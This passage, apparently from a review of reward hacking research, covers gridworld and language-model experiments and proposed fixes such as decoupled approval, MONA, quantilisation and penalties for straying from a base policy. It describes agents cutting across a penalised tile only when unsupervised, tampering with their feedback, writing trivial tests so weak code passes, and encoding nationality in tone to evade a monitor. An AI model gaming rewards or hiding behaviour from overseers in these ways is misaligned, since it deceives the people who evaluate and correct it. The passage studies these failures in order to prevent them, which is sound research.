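Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the grids, including the boat race and the absent supervisor but not the tomatoes. The objection about missing goals is much weaker here, because the models now learned from the reward itself which actions scored well.

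The training method, called GRPO, samples a group of attempts from the same starting point, four in this case, and compares each return *Rᵢ* with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Attempts with a positive *A* become more likely. If no attempt in any group contains a lap, no update can favour laps.

Before training, all four models scored near the bottom in every grid, and the gap between observed and true reward was far smaller than it later became. In the boat race, models of every size then learned to go back and forth over a single arrow. The 7B and 14B models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0. Going back and forth had no advantage over sailing laps, which had earned the untrained Thinking model slightly more observed reward. The small models came across the back-and-forth route first, and training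 reinforced it.

In the absent supervisor task, by contrast, the two smallest models learned the shortcut across the penalised tile, and their true reward stayed near 0. Two of the three 7B runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10, while the third stalled. At 14B the observed reward was about 40 and the true reward about 25, though Çağatan and Zhao ran out of budget before those runs had fully converged.

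They attribute all this to poor exploration, arguing that the models are competent enough to head straight for the nearest reward and so never discover the safe route. That explains the boat race well, but it doesn't fit the 14B model's figures for the absent supervisor. The goal is worth 50 points and the 30-point penalty is observed in only half the episodes, so an agent that always crossed the tile would average less than 35 observed and less than 20 true, however short its path. The 14B model did better on both, so it must have gone round the tile in many of the supervised episodes. The gap of about 15 between its observed and true averages is what one would expect from an agent that crosses the tile whenever nobody is watching. It seems to have found the safe route and used it when the supervisor was there, as the 2017 agents did.

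Better exploration helps a learner only when the intended behaviour earns more reward than the shortcut and the learner hasn't found that behaviour yet. Çağatan and Zhao tried prompting the model to visit new areas, giving it a longer record of its past moves, using a training method that credits individual steps, and adding a bonus for randomness. The prompt delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. The other changes made no useful difference, and a larger randomness bonus reduced the output to nonsense. In the absent-supervisor grid, even a perfect explorer would settle on the shortcut in unsupervised episodes, because it earns more reward. In the boat race, a perfect explorer would find two behaviours that earn the same reward, so the reward would not favour laps.

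For example, the low scores in Island Navigation, another of the grids, come from a failure to learn and not from a flawed reward. The observed and true rewards are the same there, yet the smaller models learned to walk into the water because drowning ends the episode, and a short episode collects fewer step penalties than a long, aimless one. Reaching the goal earned far more reward, and one 14B run did learn to reach it.

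A similar distinction matters for Gallego's *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which also put language models into versions of the gridworlds. The model could review its rewards and rewrite its own instructions, but its parameters stayed fixed. Without reflection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sailed the boat the right way round, with an observed reward of 10 and a true reward of 20. After three rounds of reflecting on reward alone, the median observed reward was −5 and the median true reward was −10. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the observed reward fell too, so reflection had led to a worse policy by either measure. The experiment used only three random seeds, one of which apparently kept the good policy, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a model concentrates on its reward.

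### Does a more capable learner do worse?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer algorithm ends up closer to what the designer wanted. If so, a reward that worked well enough for one generation of agents may fail for the next.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this idea directly with hand-written proxy rewards in several environments. Most of these rewards led to reward hacking, according to the summary in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024). Pan and colleagues also varied the size of the agent's network, its training time, how finely it could set its actions and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, the agent's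 behaviour changed abruptly in kind at a certain level of capability, and its true reward dropped sharply.

The cleaning robot illustrates how that happens. Suppose its arm moves in increments of 10 centimetres, so the robot needs six steps to clean the floor and earns 5. With increments of 5 centimetres, it needs four steps and earns 7. With increments of 2 centimetres, it can also place a cloth exactly over the lens. As the arm improves, the observed return goes 5, 7, 10 and the true return goes 5, 7, 0. A designer who had tested only the first two arms would have seen the two returns match exactly and would have had good reason to buy the third.

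But better control also makes honest work easier, so greater capability does not always lead to more cheating. Of the four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested without training, only one sailed proper laps, and it reasons at length before acting. The 14B model had a higher true reward with the supervisor than the smaller ones, though it still cheated in unsupervised episodes. In the experiments on overoptimised reward models, a larger policy did not exploit its proxy any more than a smaller one. The effect of an improvement seems to depend on which of the two behaviours it makes achievable, and that varies with the task.

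### When pushing harder starts to hurt

The third factor is how strongly training optimises the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues isolated this factor by computing policies with an exact planner that knows the whole environment, so the results did not depend on luck in exploration. They explain the results in geometric terms.

Expected return weights each reward by how often the policy earns it. One can therefore treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are those frequencies, and a reward function as an arrow pointing in the direction that raises the return fastest. The possible policies fill a region with flat walls, because an agent has limited time to divide among its activities. Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy's arrow. If the angle between this arrow and the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees, the true return also rises until the point reaches a wall.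 From there the point can only slide along the wall, which may raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

In an invented example, a robot can wipe up to 2 spills and lay up to 4 rugs. The proxy reward is 2 for each spill wiped and 1 for each rug laid, because tidy homes tend to have rugs. The owner values a wiped spill at 2 but a rug at −1, because rugs hide dirt. The numbers of spills wiped and rugs laid are averages over many episodes, so they can be fractions during training.

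| Stage of training | Spills wiped | Rugs laid | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No spills left to wipe | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| End | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

At first, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to do more of both, wiping two spills for every rug. Once the spills run out, only more rugs can raise the proxy, and the owner now loses a point for each one.

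Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for stopping early. The designer supplies an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two arrows. Training should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

where the last factor is the length of the proxy's arrow within the region of possible policies. The sine comes from a worst case. If the direction of travel makes an angle φ with the proxy's arrow, the proxy gains cos φ times the arrow's length for each unit of distance. Some reward function within θ of the proxy is falling exactly when φ and θ add up to more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ.

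With the rugs, the arrows are about 53 degrees apart and the proxy's arrow is about 2.24 long, so the limit is about 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance in the first stage and 1 in the second, which is below the limit. The rule therefore stops training at the corner between the two stages, where the true return peaks at 3.

Stopping there can also forfeit a lot of reward. Suppose the owner loves rugs, and values each at 2.2 and a wiped spill at 0.4. This true reward makes the same angle with the proxy, on the other side. It also gives 3 at the corner, but it would have given 9.6 at the end. Because the rule can't distinguish the two owners, it protects the first from a loss but denies the second this gain. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping always prevented a fall in true return but gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending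 on the environment.

The designer also has to know θ, which is harder. A designer who guessed 20 degrees for the first owner would get a limit of about 0.77, and the robot would keep laying rugs to the end. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, or from how the designer obtained the proxy. But the angle depends on everything the agent could do, so the designer can't find it by checking ordinary behaviour. In the dirt example, the camera matched the real floor perfectly until the robot covered it.

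In their experiments, the true return peaked and then fell under harder optimisation in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points from small artificial environments. The rewards were randomly generated, and the proxies ranged from almost correct to almost unrelated. In real projects, people design rewards deliberately, and the flaws agents find aren't random either, so the rate could be higher or lower.

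### Does the agent want the reward?

The explanation so far does not depend on what the agent is trying to do. People who write about these experiments often assume that it is trying to get reward, but it is disputed whether trained agents would try to.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. His main example is an agent whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press reinforces whatever went on in the network beforehand, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Even if the agent later works out that the button causes the updates to its network, it has no motive to seize the button, because training has never reinforced decisions made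 for the sake of the button.

Turner also argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward. If the reward arrives only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. Proofs that a learner converges on the reward-maximising policy don't settle the question either, because they typically require the learner to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner limits his argument to policy-gradient methods, and at the time he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. That is a large gap now, because language models are trained on text about rewards before they receive any.

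Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about an idealised agent that forms hypotheses about its goal and plans accordingly. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a simple version of the argument. A magic box displays a number for how good the world is, and a camera shows this number to the agent as its reward. Past rewards fit equally well with the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera sees. A rational agent would want to know which is right, if it could find out with little effort. So it puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which rules out the first hypothesis, and from then on the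 agent tries to raise the number the camera sees.

This is a thought experiment backed by a formal argument, and no one trained an agent to test it. In the formal version, the agent can never rule out that the sending of the reward itself pleased its designers. The popular article also claims that a sufficiently powerful agent would use all available energy to protect its camera, leaving none for people. That claim needs further assumptions about how much power an agent could gain.

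The two arguments are about different kinds of agent. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe runs the test with the paper because it already chooses actions by predicting their reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, which is built to maximise reward, would take over its reward channel, but he doubts that training in practice produces anything like AIXI. They still disagree about whether training would turn a very capable system into this kind of planner, and experiments with gridworld agents can't answer that question.

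Turner concedes that an agent that happens to press the button while exploring will become more likely to press it again, and suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand the consequences. The early tomato and REALab agents had the equivalent of the button within reach, and they abandoned their tasks for the reward, so within their small worlds they behaved much like reward optimizers.

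Their behaviour still doesn't require a desire for reward. In the ordinary policy-gradient set-up, the policy turns an observation into an action and does not take the reward as an input. If somebody froze a trained tomato agent and switched off the reward for the bucket cell, the agent would keep walking to the bucket because its parameters would not have changed.

The same caution applies to the word "fool". Krakovna and colleagues write that the simulated hand learned to "fool the human evaluator", which accurately describes what happened to the evaluator. But deceiving someone, in the ordinary sense, requires expecting them to form a false belief. No part of the training method represented the evaluator, the camera's point of view or anybody's beliefs. The hand hovered because hovering earned reward. The early experiments can show that training produces behaviour that misleads a judge,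 but not that the agent intends to mislead.

Language models make the question harder because they can describe judges and rewards, and often write out their reasoning, but behaviour alone still doesn't settle it. In one of the grids Çağatan and Zhao rebuilt, a tile may shut the agent down, and the true reward measures whether the agent accepts this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, close to the best possible, by walking straight onto the tile. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it had collected it. Without that reasoning, the agent would have appeared to accept being shut down.

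### Sixty cases, out of how many?

The best-known evidence in this field is a list of around 60 examples of specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues had collected by April 2020 from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. The list is good evidence that false success can happen with many kinds of task, evaluator and search method. Designers can also use it as a record of tricks to check for.

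We can't tell from the list of cases how often false success happens, because nobody counted the projects in which it didn't. Sixty cases would be a rate of 10 percent if there were 600 projects, but only 0.1 percent if there were 60,000. People are also much more likely to send in the boat that catches fire while going round in circles than an agent that scored slightly too well for a dull reason. The list leaves out cases that nobody noticed, and people are especially likely to miss a false success that looks convincing.

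## Reward designs that make false success harder

Knowing an agent's past tricks does little to prevent new ones. Potentials, depth lines and fresh labels each fix one kind of fault, and none helps much once the agent controls the evidence. Researchers have therefore proposed more general changes to the feedback an agent receives, or to how hard the agent optimizes for it.

### Reports from other states

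Under self-observation, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. To remedy this, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state also receive reports about the rewards of other states.

In Everitt and colleagues' two-state example, the observed rewards were 0 and 1 and at most one state was corrupt, so an ordinary agent could not find out which state was really better. Now suppose each state gives the agent a report on both states, and both reports say that the first state is worth 0 and the second 1. If the true rewards were different, both reports would be wrong, so both states would be corrupt. At most one is, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

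The general condition is that, for each state, the agent can receive reports on that state's reward either from a state the designer has made safe or from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the largest number of states that may be corrupt. With 2*q* + 1 reports, at most *q* are wrong and the rest agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward. If three states might be corrupt, seven reports on each state are enough. Under this condition, the CR agent's long-run regret per step falls to zero, when it could otherwise be close to the maximum.

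The paper's experiments do not test these theorems. The proof has the agent wander at random until it has heard everything. For a grid of 25 tiles with five actions, the proof's upper limit on the expected learning time is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, which is too high to be a useful estimate of how long learning takes.

Everitt and colleagues also consider which kinds of feedback could meet the condition. A robot whose reward sensor fails in the shower could ask a person in the kitchen how valuable it is to stand in the shower. People could give careful evaluations in the laboratory, which is a safe place, and an agent can learn from stories about how people behave almost anywhere. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because each action mostly reveals the value of nearby states. In one of their examples, an agent misperceives its supervisor in a single state, concludes that the supervisor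 wants to stay there, and suffers the maximum regret.

This assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes. That is plausible for a short-circuited sensor, but the people who mistook a hovering hand for a grasp would have made the same mistake wherever the agent was, so seven reports from them would have agreed on the wrong answer.

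### Asking about one action and taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues applied a similar idea to actions in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their agent learns from approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is once its later consequences are taken into account. The agent therefore needs to maximise only the current step's score. At each step it draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other. It carries out one, *a*, and asks the supervisor about the other, *k*. The update is

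$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \tilde{d} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid o)$$

where *d̃* is the approval the agent observes, including any corruption. This is the ordinary policy-gradient rule, except that it changes the probability of the action the agent asked about.

A cleaning robot can illustrate the paper's two-action example. Wiping the table deserves an approval score of 1. Pressing a button deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the robot then reads.

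| What the robot does | Reading if it asks about wiping | Reading if it asks about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Wipes | 1 | 0 |
| Presses | 11 | 10 |

A robot that always asks for feedback on the action it is taking gets a score of 1 when it wipes and 10 when it presses, so it learns to press. If it chooses the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, wiping scores 1 point more than pressing, whichever action it carries out. Pressing still adds 10 points, but it does so equally often for either question, so the extra points cancel on average.

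The researchers tested this in REALab, where the agent reads its feedback from movable blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

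The last figure matches the 6 percent accident rate of an agent that gained nothing by moving the blocks. Most of the improvement, though, came from switching to approval and looking only one step ahead. Decoupling removed much of what was left.

The approval came from a neural network that the researchers had trained with direct access to the true rewards. So the experiment shows that the agent mostly leaves the blocks alone when its supervisor judges accurately, but not that a person could supply such judgements over roughly 100 million steps. A person would also have to imagine the consequences of actions the agent never took.

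The proof assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all actions in a state by the same amount. An action that raised only its own score, for instance by persuading the supervisor of its merits, would break that assumption. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. It also fails in REALab, so the good results there are encouraging, but the proof does not guarantee them.

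Drawing the two actions separately was not enough for Q-learning. While the agent leans towards pressing the button, it often presses it and often asks about pressing it, so questions about pressing tend to coincide with inflated scores. The researchers corrected this by making larger updates for questions the agent asks less often. In the two-action example, the corrected method favoured the right action at least 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 without the correction.

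### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' 2019 paper on reward tampering discusses current-reward-function optimisation, which is meant for agents that could change their own reward function. In Uesato and colleagues' summary, the method learns one model of how the world changes and another of the reward, then trains the policy entirely inside those models. Nothing the policy does in the simulation can directly alter the learned reward.

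Suppose the cleaning robot could rewrite its reward code to output 100 at every step. A planner that predicts its future rewards would make this change, but not if it scored the predicted future with its current code instead. Rewriting the code cleans nothing, so the predicted camera images would still show dirt, and the current code gives those images 0.

A plan to cover the lens, however, still scores well, because it changes only the code's input and leaves the code as the designer wrote it. The robot correctly predicts a black image, and today's code gives 1 to any image with no mess in it. To protect the sensor too, the code would have to score the predicted dirt instead of the predicted image. That is essentially Hibbard's answer to the delusion box, and the designer would again have to find the dirt inside the agent's model of the world.

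### Looking only one step ahead

Armstrong's robot gained nothing at the moment it pushed a block in front of the camera. The push paid off only later, when the robot could put more blocks in the hole. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for such preparations. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and its agent chooses the action that maximises

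$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. Rewards from later steps don't affect how training changes the current action. The agent can still learn long plans if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

The researchers tried this in a small version of Armstrong's grid with two blocks. Each block in the hole adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when the camera detects a block in the hole. They computed the agent's behaviour with a planning algorithm and took the approval from a policy that already did the task properly. The agent pushed in one block, as intended, when its horizon was one step, but with a long enough horizon it blocked the camera and pushed in both.

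Adding noise to the approval made the one-step agent worse at the task, so the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent did well and left the camera alone. But a designer would have to find that horizon without being able to see the trick the agent would use at longer horizons.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with two steps each. In the coding task, the model first wrote tests for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but very simple tests, such as a set whose tests all had the same answer, and then passed them with poor programs. With MONA, its observed reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality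 tests.

In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone. It described the debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as very low, but wrote that the same figures left an otherwise identical English teacher very little disposable income. With MONA, the model scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.

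The monitor may not have taught the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

MONA failed when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision from the rewrite, and the approval was the reward for that decision. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. An overseer who waits for the outcome before giving approval can therefore bring back the problem that MONA is supposed to remove.

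MONA also does not prevent a trick that is rewarded immediately. In the room with four pieces of dirt, covering the lens gives the robot a reward of 1 on that step, while cleaning the first piece gives 0. The robot would cover the lens unless the overseer's approval was more than 1 higher for cleaning than for covering the lens. Likewise, a coding model can, in a single step, write a program that recognises the tests and returns the stored answers. Designers can make the steps smaller so that an overseer can judge each one, but the overseer still has to judge correctly.

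An agent trained with MONA won't learn good plans that its overseer fails to understand. AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way, because its value surprised human experts. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and suggest more monitoring first. In all three of their test tasks, the agent can exploit a flaw in the reward, so MONA's better results there don't measure how much worse it would perform where the reward is sound.

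### Choosing at random among good options

If one state's reward is falsely high, an agent that always seeks the highest reward will end up there. Quantilisation makes the agent less strict about maximising reward. In the simple version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. This method needs no feedback beyond the ordinary reward.

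To see how well this must work, suppose that at least a share 1 − δ of all |*S*| states have an observed reward of δ or more. At most *q* of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are truly worth 0. The agent's expected true reward per step is then at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,|S|}\right)$$

A low threshold lets in mediocre states, while a high one leaves so few candidates that the corrupt ones make up a large share. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(*q*/|*S*|), which limits the long-run regret per step to

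$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. It rises to 0.36 at 4 percent and 0.69 at 20 percent, so the guarantee weakens quickly.

In the hundred-state world, the CR agent settled in the state with the highest reading and collected 0.01 per step. With two corrupt states, the formula sets δ at about 0.86, so a quantilising agent would choose among the fifteen states with readings from 0.86 to 1.00. Only one of those readings is false, and the agent would average about 0.86.

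Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation in their grid of 25 tiles, where Q-learning had spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The last column is what one would expect from the agent's definition, because the only tiles above any of the three thresholds are the goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and the corrupt tile.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Predicted for any of these δ |
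|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to the prediction and far better than Q-learning's. With one goal tile, they fall short of the prediction, drastically at δ = 0.8, the value the formula gives for one corrupt tile in 25. The shortfall is too large to be chance, and Everitt and colleagues don't explain it. The regret bound doesn't apply to this grid because it requires high rewards to be common, and most tiles were worth only 0.1.

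The averages also don't show how differently the runs ended. An agent that picks a goal tile earns 0.9 per step from then on, and one that picks the corrupt tile earns nothing. Even with four goal tiles, a designer who trains a single agent should expect about a one-in-five chance that it ends up on the corrupt tile for good.

Simpler kinds of randomness do not work as well. Everitt and colleagues also tried softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favors those that look best. Its average true reward was between 0.03 and 0.11.

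Most tasks don't let an agent collect reward by staying in one place, so it would have to choose among policies instead of states. Picking a high-scoring policy at random doesn't work, because a boat could circle the same lagoon in countless slightly different ways. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a version that chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. This version must first estimate the value of every fixed policy. A grid of 25 tiles with five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ such policies, even without randomisation, and the researchers call this version unsuitable for practical use.

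### Staying close to a trusted policy

To prevent hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the agent for straying from the base policy that their definition relies on. The penalty compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. The agent maximises

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

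where the μ's are the visit frequencies. To compute χ², one squares each difference in frequency, divides it by the base policy's frequency, and adds up the results. The standard deviation σ and the correlation *r* between proxy and true reward both describe the base policy's behaviour. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains, a weaker correlation means a heavier penalty.

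The formula comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder averages out under the base policy, but under another policy it can add at most λ√χ² to the proxy return. If the proxy return rises by more than that, some of the gain must come from the true reward.

For the room with four pieces of dirt, suppose the base policy cleans in 99 episodes out of 100 and covers the lens in the other. The camera's reading then matches the floor on 99 percent of steps, which makes *r* about 0.98 and λ about 0.1. Covering the lens every time would raise the observed reward per step from 0.70 to 1, a gain of 0.30. But the lens would then always be covered, compared with 1 percent of the time under the base policy, so √χ² would be about 10 and the penalty about 0.98. The penalty exceeds the gain, so the robot would score lower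 by switching. It would also score lower if it stopped covering the lens altogether, because the penalty discourages improvements on the base policy as well.

If the base policy never covers its lens, *r* is 1 and λ is 0, while χ² for covering is infinite, so the formula gives no answer and the designer has to set the penalty some other way. Even in less extreme cases, the designer has to estimate *r* without the true reward to measure it against.

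Laidlaw and colleagues report that their penalty led to higher true reward in all the environments they tested, including several that Pan and colleagues had used to study reward hacking. It also did better than the standard penalty, which compares the policies' action probabilities in each state. The dirt example suggests why, since covering the lens takes one unusual action. The robot can then behave quite normally, but it remains in states that the base policy hardly ever visits. In practice, a neural network has to estimate the difference between the visit frequencies by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, so the safeguard relies on another learned model, which could also fail in some cases.

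### Warnings that are separate from the reward

In Gallego's gridworld experiments, a language model that reflected on its rewards ended up sailing the boat the wrong way round. His main proposal adds a danger signal that identifies the dangerous steps after each episode, but not why they were dangerous or how severe the danger was. The model again learns only by rewriting its own instructions, so this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Each run had three rounds of three episodes, with three random seeds per grid.

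In a grid where pushing a box into a corner subtracts 10 hidden points, the median true reward was 43 with warnings and 35 without, for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's new instructions included the correct rule that entering a box's cell from the north was dangerous, which nobody had told it. A single warning per episode, without the step number, gave equally good final results in the three grids where Gallego compared the two kinds of warning.

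The results were less clear in the absent-supervisor grid, where the safe route earns 41 on both measures and crossing the penalised tile has a true reward of 17. Gallego writes that both models reached 41, but Claude's median in his results is only 25. One of Claude's three runs averaged 25 in its final round without any warnings. The scores imply that it crossed the tile in two supervised episodes. In those episodes, the visible reward already included the penalty and the danger signal stayed off, so the lack of warnings did not prove that the behaviour was safe.

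False alarms did moderate damage on average. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, the true reward across the five grids fell by 15 percent. But in the absent supervisor grid, it fell from 41 to 17 when a fifth of harmless steps triggered a warning. Gallego did not test missed warnings, but he expects them to do more harm than false alarms.

The comparison with reflection on reward alone is also less fair than it looks. After every episode, the program sent that model a message saying there had been no safety warnings, even when it had done something dangerous. The model did worse with this false reassurance, but the comparison doesn't show how it would have done with no safety information.

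A larger difficulty is that the program computed the warnings from the hidden true reward. In the absent supervisor grid, the warnings appear exactly when the visible penalty is missing, so they largely replace it. Gallego replies that flagging a dangerous step is easier than writing rules for safe behaviour, since a reviewer may recognise a violation without being able to explain it. That seems right for a box stuck in a corner, but it is less clear for false success, where recognising the violation is usually the hard part. His five grids did not include the tomato garden, where a monitor that received the agent's own images would register every plant as watered and send no warning.
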